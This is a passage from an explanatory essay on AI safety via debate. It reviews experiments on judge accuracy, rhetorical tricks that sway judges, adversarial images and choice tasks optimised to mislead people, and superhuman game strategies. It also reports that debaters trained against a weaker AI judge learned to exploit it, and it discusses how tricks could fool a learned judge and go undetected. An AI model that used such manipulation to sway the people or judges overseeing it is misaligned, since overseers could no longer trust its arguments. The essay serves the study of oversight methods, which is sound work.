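Michael and colleagues also looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes, and often found several in one debate. In 46 per cent of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38 per cent, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after a single round. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8 per cent, or about two debates. But the team could list only the causes they recognised in the transcripts. If a debater had used an alien strategy by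 chance, the researchers would probably have blamed the mistake on something else.

### More persuasive debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters on the same kind of question. They trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with each other and explained their decisions. These judges were right 60 per cent of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78 per cent after a consultancy and 88 per cent after a debate. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

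In another part of the study, Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by having another model, imitating the judge, pick the most convincing of several drafts. In other versions, a model criticised a draft so that the debater could improve it. Across 20 versions of the debaters, the more persuasive ones made the judge more accurate. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending the right answer than at defending a wrong one. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

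The judge in these comparisons was another AI system, usually GPT-4-Turbo. The human judges saw debates between copies of one strong debater, so their results can't show whether a more persuasive debater helps human judges.

The experiment's rules may also explain why persuasion favoured the truth. Software checked every quotation against the story, and judges were told to trust only verified ones. The stronger debaters used more verified quotations. AI judges became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, and more accurate when they removed the arguments instead. A debater could win by finding the right passage, and the story presumably had more good passages supporting the true answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

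### Missing knowledge and weaker thinking

Hiding a text from the judge imitates only part of the gap between debaters and judge. In one of the stories, a machine carrying people to its masters on an alien ship finally agrees to take them back to the Moon. A judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know this, but once a debater quotes the relevant line, the judge can understand it and knows as much about that point as the debaters do.

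If the judge were a weaker thinker than the debaters, a quotation wouldn't be enough. A debater could show the judge the faulty step in a long proof, and the judge might still not see the error. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to information, and Michael and colleagues make a similar point about their own experiment.

Michael and colleagues also caution that some dishonest strategies may be able to beat the judges, but that their human debaters couldn't find them or gave up on them too soon. If so, the judges' 84 per cent accuracy came partly from the dishonest debaters' mistakes. The shared-cognition claim predicts this, because student debaters can try only the tricks that occur to students. The researchers suggest training AI debaters hard enough to find these strategies if they exist.

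### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges in the science-fiction debates started with no opinion about the stories. Newer experiments use real subjects that people may already be wrong about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued from scientific sources, either as two debaters or as one consultant.

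Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancies. Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate, but the accuracy of judges with mainstream views fell from 63.4 to about 56 per cent after consultancies.

The opponent helped mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 49 per cent of the time. In debates, where a second debater defended the correct answer, judges who started out right kept it 80 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on how sure they had been. But debates were worse at correcting mistaken judges, because the dishonest debater gave them a reason to keep their original answer. An honest consultant who disagreed with a mistaken judge changed the judge's mind 75 per cent of the time, while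 debates corrected only 33 to 62 per cent of mistaken judges.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. 507 people judged questions about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges held a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners had never existed. The AI had the advantage because it knew more about these subjects and could probably argue better, not because the researchers hid a text from the judges.

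Among judges who read a debate and then answered the question it was about, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The rise after debate is statistically significant, but the judges began below 50 per cent because so many held false beliefs, so a debate that merely confused them would also have raised their score. Their final score was 53 right answers from 92 judges, which isn't clearly better than tossing a coin.

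This experiment comes closest to testing a gap in reasoning ability, because Claude Opus 4.5 reasons far better than the debaters of 2023. But it also knows far more about mirror life than a layperson does, and the experiment can't separate the effects of reasoning and knowledge. The researchers also told each debater to stick to one line of reasoning, partly because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have moved towards agreement.

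The table compares the experiments. In the last two rows, "without debaters" means the judges' answers before they read a debate.

| Year | Debaters | What the judges lacked | Without debaters | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Hired writers | Time to read the story | 75% | Not tested | 72% |
| 2023 | Mostly student debaters | The story | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
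| 2023 | GPT-4 | The story | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| 2024 | GPT-4-Turbo | The story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | Sources and expertise | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Expertise | 41% | 49% | 58% |

The rows differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. For example, the 2024 judges had weeks of practice, while each of the 2026 judges saw only one debate. Still, accuracy was highest where debaters could prove their claims with verified quotations from a text that contained the answer. Superhuman debaters may often have to argue about questions for which no such text exists.

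### Four tricks in detective stories

All these debaters tried to win, but nobody told them to use particular rhetorical tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, published in October 2026, Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University told debaters to use such tricks.

The experiment used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. Both debaters had the whole story and could not invent facts. Each spoke three times, first describing the case, then making an accusation, and finally replying to the other side. The judges read only the debate.

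For each story, the researchers made one ordinary debate and 16 in which one side used a trick. The side accusing the culprit used each of the four tricks in two of these 16, and the side accusing the rival used each in two others. There were 68 debates in all. The table gives the estimated effect of each trick in percentage points.

| Trick | What the debater did | Shift towards that side |
|---|---|---|
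| Anchoring | Kept returning to one opening fact as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 |
| Verbosity | Added another reason, with more facts and explanation | 11.1 |
| Fallacies | Reasoned badly, for example by pretending there were only two possibilities | 7.1 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or technical language | 7.2 |

The researchers recruited 400 people online, paid them $4.50 each and offered 50 cents more for a correct verdict. They excluded 29 people who read implausibly fast and two who couldn't say what the story was about, which left 369 judges who had each judged one debate.

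Taken together, the tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The first speaker persuaded 66.9 per cent of judges when it used a trick and 49.7 per cent when its opponent did. The average effect is half of that 17.2-point difference.

No single trick had a statistically significant effect, because only about 75 judges saw each one. The researchers also found no evidence that some tricks worked better than others. The verbosity result is hard to interpret because the longer speeches contained real additional evidence, so a judge who found them more convincing may have been reasoning well. But the other three tricks had an average effect of about 7.8 points, so the extra evidence explains little of the overall shift.

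In the ordinary debates, 70.8 per cent of judges sided with the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used a trick. The tricks therefore seem to have helped only the second speaker, perhaps because a side that is already ahead has little to gain from them. Only 72 judges took part in the ordinary debates, so this pattern could also be due to chance.

### Accuracy

Judges were right about 51 per cent of the time both with and without rhetorical tricks. The tricks did sway judges, but the researchers gave them equally often to the true and false sides, so the effects cancelled out. The published figures imply that judges were right about 60 per cent of the time when the true side used a trick and about 43 per cent when the false side did, so they usually chose a false accusation that used a trick over a true one that didn't.

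More surprisingly, judges did no better than chance in the ordinary debates. This may be because the debaters had so little freedom. The researchers chose each side's evidence in advance and gave both sides the same template, which fixed the number, order and purpose of their sentences. Each debater replied to a summary of the opponent's planned argument, not its actual words. An honest debater who noticed a fatal flaw in the other side's case couldn't drop the plan to attack that flaw. The original debate proposal depends on honest debaters being able to do this.

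Accuracy also varied widely between stories, from 72 per cent for one about a missing quarterback to 29 per cent for one about a stolen briefcase. This undermines another of the paper's findings, that judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The true side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the first two stories may just have been easier. The main result doesn't have this problem, because both sides used every trick in every story.

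In one story, a guest at a cocktail party steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom. The culprit's pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, while the innocent colonel wears a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the judges who explained their verdict by physical evidence such as the heel marks, 29 of 34 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons. Many of the judges who were wrong reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. People who have already chosen the right suspect may cite the best evidence against her, so this doesn't prove that telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

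### Whether judges noticed

After the verdict, the researchers asked judges whether they had noticed biased arguing. Of those who had read a debate with a trick, 55 per cent said yes, but so did 49 per cent of those who had read an ordinary debate. Only 30 per cent identified the side that had used the trick, and 11 per cent identified the trick itself, though the questionnaire described all four. Judges recognised verbosity most often, at 21 per cent, and each of the other tricks about 8 per cent of the time.

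Judges who correctly identified which side was using a trick voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent among the other judges. Noticing the trick may have helped them resist it. But judges were asked about tricks only after giving their verdict, so those who had just voted against a side may have been readier to call it biased. The judges who identified the side using the trick were also no more accurate than the others, perhaps because distrusting a trick leads to the wrong verdict when the honest side uses it.

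Judges who said they were familiar with the trick in their debate fell for it as often as those who weren't. The most confident judges were right less than half the time.

The researchers took all four tricks from published work on bias and could explain each one in a sentence, so none of this is evidence of alien strategies. The study does show that a trick familiar to researchers can still go unnoticed by most of the people it is used on. Professional judges in the anchoring experiments had the same difficulty.

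### Did the study show that debate is compromised?

The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side using the trick and reused the opponent's speeches word for word. In one example of jargon, a discrepancy in a witness's account becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency". A real opponent could have told the judge that this only means the witness got a time wrong. The study measures the effect of tricks that go unanswered, so it can't show whether debate would have exposed them.

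The researchers also selected the debates before any person saw them. Six AI models judged each one, and a version with a trick stayed in the study only if it moved at least one model towards the side using the trick and moved none away. Otherwise, the researchers generated it again. This selection probably makes the tricks look more powerful than unselected ones would, but it is partly reasonable because training would also favour whatever works.

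A bigger problem is that the ordinary debates did not go through the same selection. When an AI rewrites a speech until it sways another AI, it may also make the speech clearer or better argued, and some of the 8.6 points may come from that rather than from jargon or fallacies. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to put speeches without tricks through the same rewriting process and check whether those changed verdicts too.

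They also didn't compare debate with consultancy, or with judges who read the story on their own. The same tricks might sway people much more when a single adviser uses them. In that case, debate would be imperfect but still better than consultancy.

The title therefore claims more than the study shows. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that familiar tricks can influence judges who hear both sides, at least when neither side mentions the tricks. Liu and colleagues are more cautious in the text, writing that debate "is not a hopeless endeavor". They suggest, but haven't tested, having judges check each side's evidence, logic and replies before deciding.

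Judges chose the side with the trick 59 per cent of the time, and even an effect this modest could matter in training. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, so they didn't test whether training would produce them. Carro and colleagues cite some evidence that it can when the judge is an AI. In that 2026 work, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it, even as accuracy on mathematical problems improved.

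In self-play, both debaters would learn the same tricks. The tricks might cancel out, leaving the judge with two equally wordy speeches, or they might help one side more. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, making both debaters more persuasive helped the true side, but the judges were AIs and the quotations were verified. In the detective stories, tricks seem to have helped the true and false sides about equally, but no debate had both sides using them. A better test would train both debaters to persuade human judges and let each respond to what the other wrote. If judges became less accurate as training went on, that would be much stronger evidence that debate is compromised.

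## Images and choice tasks optimised to mislead people

The tricks in the detective stories came from published research on bias. A debater in training could find tricks without knowing that research, by trying huge numbers of inputs and keeping whatever changed the verdict. The clearest examples of such a search involve pictures and simple choices rather than arguments.

### Making an adversarial example

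An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered by optimisation so that a system, or a person, misjudges it. The usual target is a neural network that takes an image and gives a probability for each of several categories, such as "elephant" and "clock". The network receives the image as a list of numbers for the red, green and blue in each pixel. A slight increase in any one number changes the probabilities slightly. The gradient lists these effects for every number, and a computer can calculate them all at once.

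To make the network mistake an elephant for a clock, an attacker nudges every number in the direction that makes "clock" more probable, recalculates the gradient and repeats. The attacker also sets a limit, often that no number may move more than a few steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If x is the original image and δ is the change so far, each round replaces δ with

Proj(δ − η∇L(x + δ)).

Here L measures how far the network is from answering "clock", ∇L is its gradient, η sets the size of the step, and Proj keeps the change within the limit. Each number changes very little, but an image can contain more than 100,000 of them, and the changes all push the network towards "clock". Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that a network may then classify the elephant as a clock with high confidence,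 while a person might dismiss the change as harmless noise.

Researchers cannot calculate the gradient of a human brain, so they attack neural networks and test whether the results also fool people. They try this because an alteration that fools one network often fools others with a different design or training, especially if the attacker optimised it against several networks at once.

### Brief glimpses and longer looks

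Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, optimised image alterations against ten neural networks with an added layer that blurs images roughly as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The alterations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which was noticeable but generally not enough to mislead someone with unlimited time to look.

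Because any noise might make a picture harder to recognise, the researchers ran a control in which they turned each alteration upside down before adding it. This kept its strength but almost eliminated its effect on networks. People made more mistakes when the alteration was the right way up. Veerabadran and colleagues, who appear to have reanalysed the same data, put the difference at between 4 and 9 percentage points. In another test, with slightly larger alterations, both answers were wrong. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "dog" and "cat". They chose the answer the picture had been altered towards more often than chance, so the alteration was pushing them towards a particular mistake.

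Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. Participants saw two altered copies of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given object or animal, such as a cat. The picture might show an omelette, with one copy altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The alterations ranged from 2 to 16 steps. People agreed with the networks about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. When the question was about trucks, they tended to choose the other copy, so they weren't just picking the noisier picture.

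At 2 steps, people followed the alteration 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A neural network not used to make the alterations followed them 85.3 per cent of the time. According to Google DeepMind (2024), whose researchers worked on the study, participants typically felt their choice was arbitrary.

This is closer to an alien strategy than anything in the persuasion experiments. People didn't know what was influencing them, and the researchers could describe it only in part. People tended to prefer alterations with stronger edges, but the correlation was weak. The influence was very small and appeared only when neither copy had an obvious advantage. When participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16 steps.

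A judge with good reasons to prefer one debater might be just as hard to move. But on a close question, even a shift of two percentage points could help a debater. Distinguishing that shift from luck would take about 2,500 verdicts, far more than one judge would ever give but not many for a training run.

Forcing people to choose can also exaggerate how closely they agree with machines. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, by Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), re-examined an earlier claim that people can work out how networks will label strange images. One image contained a fluorescent orange curve, which a network labelled a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice if nothing else on the list is orange or curved, so the researchers tested people with more plausible alternatives, such as a table lamp. They argued that the agreement between people and networks was weak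 and depended on the images and the design of the experiment. The omelette experiment is less open to this objection because it compared answers to two different questions about the same pair of pictures.

### Networks that resist attack

Ordinary neural networks are imperfect models of human vision. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018) scanned three people's brains and found that activity in the visual areas largely matched what the people recognised, even when a convolutional network mislabelled the same picture (*Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*).

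In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks. Developers train such a network by attacking it while it learns and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. Fooling it afterwards takes a larger change to the image, and the changes that succeed tend to look more meaningful to people.

The researchers limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. They scaled every colour value to between 0 and 1, squared all the changes, added them up and took the square root. By this measure, two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. At a limit of 30, spreading the change evenly over the image's 150,528 values would change each by about 20 on a scale of 0 to 255. Random changes of that size don't stop people recognising what a picture shows.

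The 119 participants saw pictures for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. At a budget of 30, they no longer named the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers altered pictures to make people choose a particular animal, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Alterations designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect. This is consistent with the omelette experiment, because comparing two copies of a picture can reveal influences too weak to change what people say it shows.

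Letting people look for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference, but a debate judge might have an hour. It is also unclear whether these people were mistaken, because "bird" may be a reasonable answer if an attacker adds enough of a bird to a picture of a dog. Gaziv and colleagues say that some of their pictures recognisably combine features of two animals. In these experiments, people seem to have been able to see the alterations that had large effects, while the subtlest alterations had very small effects.

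Even the toughened networks don't match people exactly. People were disrupted as much as the networks only when the change was about twice as large, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) cautions that a network can resist attack without sorting images as people do.

### Changes in the brain

Subtle alterations to an image can have large effects on brain cells. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded activity in a high-level visual area of three macaque monkeys, typically from about ten sites at a time. They showed a monkey thousands of pictures, fitted a network overnight to predict how each site would respond, and used it to design alterations to activate some sites without affecting the others. The next day, they tested the altered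 images on the same monkey.

The altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals, but they typically moved activity in the intended direction by 2.7 standard deviations, when the whole normal range from weakest to strongest response is about four. One site that produced 54 to 294 electrical spikes a second for ordinary pictures averaged 514 for the altered ones. The alterations had to be tailored to each picture, because the network predicted that no single alteration would work on all of them. The network also overestimated the strength of the effects.

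The researchers did not test whether the monkeys saw or behaved any differently. They suggest that many patterns of brain activity may correspond to much the same perception, so a large change in the cells' activity might not affect what the animal sees. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) compared networks with existing human brain scans, but noted that nobody knows how the human brain responds to alterations of this kind.

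### Steering people's choices

Judging a debate is a decision, so experiments on choice are more relevant than experiments on vision. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first trained a neural network on records of people doing a simple task, until it could predict their next choice from what had happened so far. They then trained a second program, the adversary, which controlled part of the task. The adversary practised on the first network because it needed many attempts and people respond too slowly. It earned a reward whenever the network behaved as the researchers wanted. Finally, they tested the adversary on people.

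In one task, people chose repeatedly between two squares and earned a cent whenever they found a reward. The adversary aimed to make them prefer one square but had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each. The 157 participants chose the target square 70 per cent of the time.

The adversary rewarded the target square often at the start. Once people had settled on it, the adversary placed the other square's rewards on turns when they were choosing the target. In simulations, it could also exploit a habit of switching. If someone tried the other square, found nothing and was likely to go back to the target, the adversary placed a reward behind the square they had just left.

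In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared and had no information about how people were performing. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end, when people were more likely to slip, but still spread them out. If the rare shapes had all come together, people would have needed to stay alert only for a short time.

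The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, a person received 20 units of money and gave some to a partner. The experimenters tripled the gift, and the partner decided how much to return. An adversary playing the partner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. The researchers trained another adversary to equalise the two players' earnings, and it narrowed the gap.

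People can understand all these tactics once someone explains them, and the last is an old confidence trick, so they look more like familiar strategies than alien ones. Participants were at a disadvantage because they never learned what lay behind the square they hadn't chosen. The adversary could exploit human habits without being taught any psychology, because it found tactics that worked on a good model of human choice.

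*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reports that mathematical models also did better than psychological principles in an academic competition to bias people's choices. The organisers recruited 3,521 people and paired each with a single algorithm. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one of the competing algorithms, which rewarded the target side in a regular pattern and suspended the pattern when people chose the other side.

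The model has to fit the people it represents. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary got the network that imitated people to choose the target square 76.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it got people to. When they instead trained an adversary on a standard learning algorithm and tested it on the same network, the figure fell to 58.1 per cent.

### A search against a fixed judge

In these experiments, no opponent argued for the other square. The digit experiment in the 2018 debate paper had two opposing players, but its judge was a neural network, so they could search for weaknesses in the judge itself rather than in a model of it.

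Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise handwritten digits, drawn in white on black, from six white pixels chosen at random. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar saw the whole image and each named a digit. They then took turns revealing white pixels until the judge had six. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake any. The judge picked whichever of the two named digits fitted the pixels better. Before each move, the players' program tried 10,000 possible continuations and checked how the judge would rule on each.

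The liar tried all nine wrong digits and won the image if any of them fooled the judge, but the honest player still won 88.9 per cent of the images. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. The honest player's success depended heavily on making the liar commit to one digit at the start. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest player won only 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

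The lies that still succeeded clustered on 8 and 9, whereas the judge's errors before the debate were spread across the digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because players could reveal only white pixels. Most of the strokes in a 5 also fit an 8, so showing more of the 5 does little to rule out the 8. The honest player needed to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would be white, which the rules didn't allow.

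Debate therefore made the judge much more accurate, and the search also found where the judge was weakest. The researchers could suggest a cause once they saw which lies had succeeded. But someone who knew only that the judge was 88.9 per cent accurate would have had no reason to be especially suspicious when a player claimed to see an 8.

### From pixels to arguments

To find a judge's weak points in this way, a debater needs an accurate model of the judge, many trials and a wide range of possible inputs. The table compares how far the experiments and two ways of training AI debaters meet these conditions.

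| Search | Model of the judge | Trials | What the searcher can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | Networks trained on photographs | Often hundreds or thousands of steps per image | Every colour value, within a limit |
| Choice tasks | Network trained on people's choices | Very many simulated games | Rewards, timing or repayments |
| Digit game | The judge itself | 10,000 per move | Which white pixels to reveal |
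| Debate with only human judges | Whatever the debater learns from their verdicts | As many as people have time to judge | Claims, evidence, wording and order |
| Debate with a learned judge | Network trained on human verdicts | As many as the developers can afford to run | Claims, evidence, wording and order |

If people judged every debate, debaters would have few chances to test their arguments. Testing 10,000 versions of one statement, as many as the digit players tried for each move, would take a judge nearly 1,700 hours at ten minutes per version. A debater could still learn what works across many debates, but it couldn't search as thoroughly for the best way to win a particular one.

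Having people judge every debate would be too expensive, so Irving and colleagues proposed training a model to predict people's verdicts and letting it judge most debates. This would remove most of the limit on trials. The debater wouldn't need the learned judge's gradient either, since the digit players and the adversary in the choice tasks managed without one by trying things and observing the results.

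The learned judge's accuracy is less clear. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* used 617,871 choices by 862 people to model a single task with four options, and a verdict on a scientific dispute depends on much more than a record of recent rewards. But a language model has already been trained on a great deal of human argument and may need fewer examples. In the persuasion experiments, a reward model trained on about 56,000 conversations could already pick more convincing replies.

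An inaccurate learned judge might protect people from manipulation, but it would not protect the training, because a debater that fools the judge wins even if no person would fall for the same argument. Irving and colleagues suggest showing some debates to both the learned judge and a person to see whether they agree. This would catch tricks that work only on the model. If a trick fools people too, the two verdicts will match and the trick will go undetected.

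Correcting the learned judge could also make the remaining tricks more dangerous. Developers would presumably retrain it on human verdicts from the debates it got wrong. Dezfouli and colleagues propose much the same cycle for influencing people. If an adversary works on the model but not on people, the experimenter adds the people's responses to the data, retrains the model and tries again. Image attacks designed against toughened networks also worked much better on people than those designed against ordinary networks. A learned judge trained to resist every trick that people resist may be vulnerable mainly to tricks that also work on people.

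A debater can't adjust a word as slightly as a pixel can be shifted, by two steps out of 255, and the judge can read every change. But there are still a great many possible arguments. A debater with 20 true facts and room for six can choose and order them in about 28 million ways. A lawyer might seriously consider a dozen of these, whereas a program with a learned model of the judge could score a large share of them. In the murder-trial experiments, changing only the order of the evidence had a large effect on verdicts. The original proposal's limit on the length of statements reduces the options, but a debater can still plan several statements to work together.

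Debate judges also have more time than most of the people in the image experiments. They can reread a claim and check whether it supports the conclusion. This would probably remove some weaknesses, just as most mistakes about glimpsed pictures disappeared when people could look for longer. But if the learned judge imitates people who have taken their time, training will favour whatever tricks still work on those people.

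## What superhuman game play shows about unforeseen strategies

An AI system that practises against itself may also find strategies that no person has thought of. The clearest examples come from board games, because people had studied them for centuries before computers overtook the best players.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

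Move 37 of the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side facing the centre. Players knew the shape well, but AlphaGo used it on the fifth line, farther from the edge than usual. Dean (2026) writes in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators said no human would play it. In *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a spectator writes that one commentator, Michael Redmond, took the move for a transmission error. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *what was so great about move 37* says the commentators first called it a misclick, then a bad move, and finally accepted it.

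Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind quotes Lee as saying the move changed his mind about the program: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

People who praised the move afterwards knew that AlphaGo had won, which makes any move look better. A later computer analysis gives the move some support that doesn't depend on hindsight. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the game-analysis site AI Sensei reports that KataGo, a newer superhuman program, would have played one other exchange first and then made the same move.

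After AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Google reported that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing AlphaGo's move 37. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one he won. People can therefore play very unlikely moves too, and a move's rarity doesn't show that people couldn't understand it.

### Why self-play leaves human habits behind

According to Dean, DeepMind first trained a neural network to predict strong players' moves, using about 30 million moves from an online Go server. This network estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a strong human would play move 37. It was a weak player, winning only 11 per cent of its games against Pachi, an older Go program.

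DeepMind then had the network play against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After more than a million games, the network beat Pachi 85 per cent of the time. It played another 30 million games against itself, and DeepMind used these to train a second network to estimate each side's chance of winning from any position.

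During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. The network that imitated humans suggested moves, and the second network scored the positions they led to. AlphaGo could still choose a move that people almost never play if the positions after it scored well, regardless of whether an expert would approve.

Human players learn from teachers who correct moves that look wrong, so students seldom play those moves or find out whether they work. A mistaken rule can survive this way for generations. After losing to a later version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top player, Ke Jie, said that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong" about Go. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a few months later AlphaGo Zero, which trained without any human games, beat that version 89 games to 11.

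People have studied persuasion for a long time too, but the example of Go suggests that they may still have missed some strong methods.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) investigated in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* whether people can learn to understand such strategies. They searched the neural network of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess from the rules alone, for ideas that human games seemed to lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

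The network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, z. In a given position, AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves and prefers one. The researchers looked for a second list of numbers, v, that would distinguish the preferred sequence from worse ones at every step t:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t).

Here z⁺ comes from the preferred sequence and z⁻ from a worse one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If AlphaZero was avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. Of all the lists v that met the condition, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to make most entries zero. Each chosen v was a candidate for what they call a "concept".

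To find concepts worth teaching, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each candidate and checked whether it improved on new positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games could account for them about as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games.

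Each grandmaster attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The puzzle counts in the table were calculated from the study design and the published percentages.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
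| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The numbers are small, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group of grandmasters studied other AlphaZero games, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style in general. The researchers ran such a comparison only with the weaker program, which learned much less from randomly chosen positions.

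In one chess puzzle, White's queen and rooks are attacking a weakened king, and most players would press the attack. AlphaZero instead pulls the queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but it is the only way to keep the advantage. The journal version of the paper, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and says that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters learned from examples rather than from a stated rule.

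One grandmaster failed to learn a concept that involved gaining space while behind in material. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another puzzle afterwards. AlphaZero would also leave its king less protected than usual, which goes against what chess players learn as beginners.

Most of these ideas used familiar elements of chess in places where human rules of thumb advise against them, much as move 37 used a familiar shape in an unusual place. That is encouraging because it means experts can sometimes follow a strategy they would never have found. But the researchers selected concepts that another learner could pick up quickly, so the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is beyond human understanding. The grandmasters also knew that the solutions were good, whereas a judge studying a debate wouldn't know which arguments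 were examples of a trick.

### What professional Go players learned

Go players have had much longer to learn from AI. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived in 2016 and 2017.

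Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before superhuman AI, the move that first departed from all earlier games scored about 0.61 points worse on the researchers' quality index than other moves, so professionals had reason to distrust new moves. Afterwards the difference was about 0.09 points.

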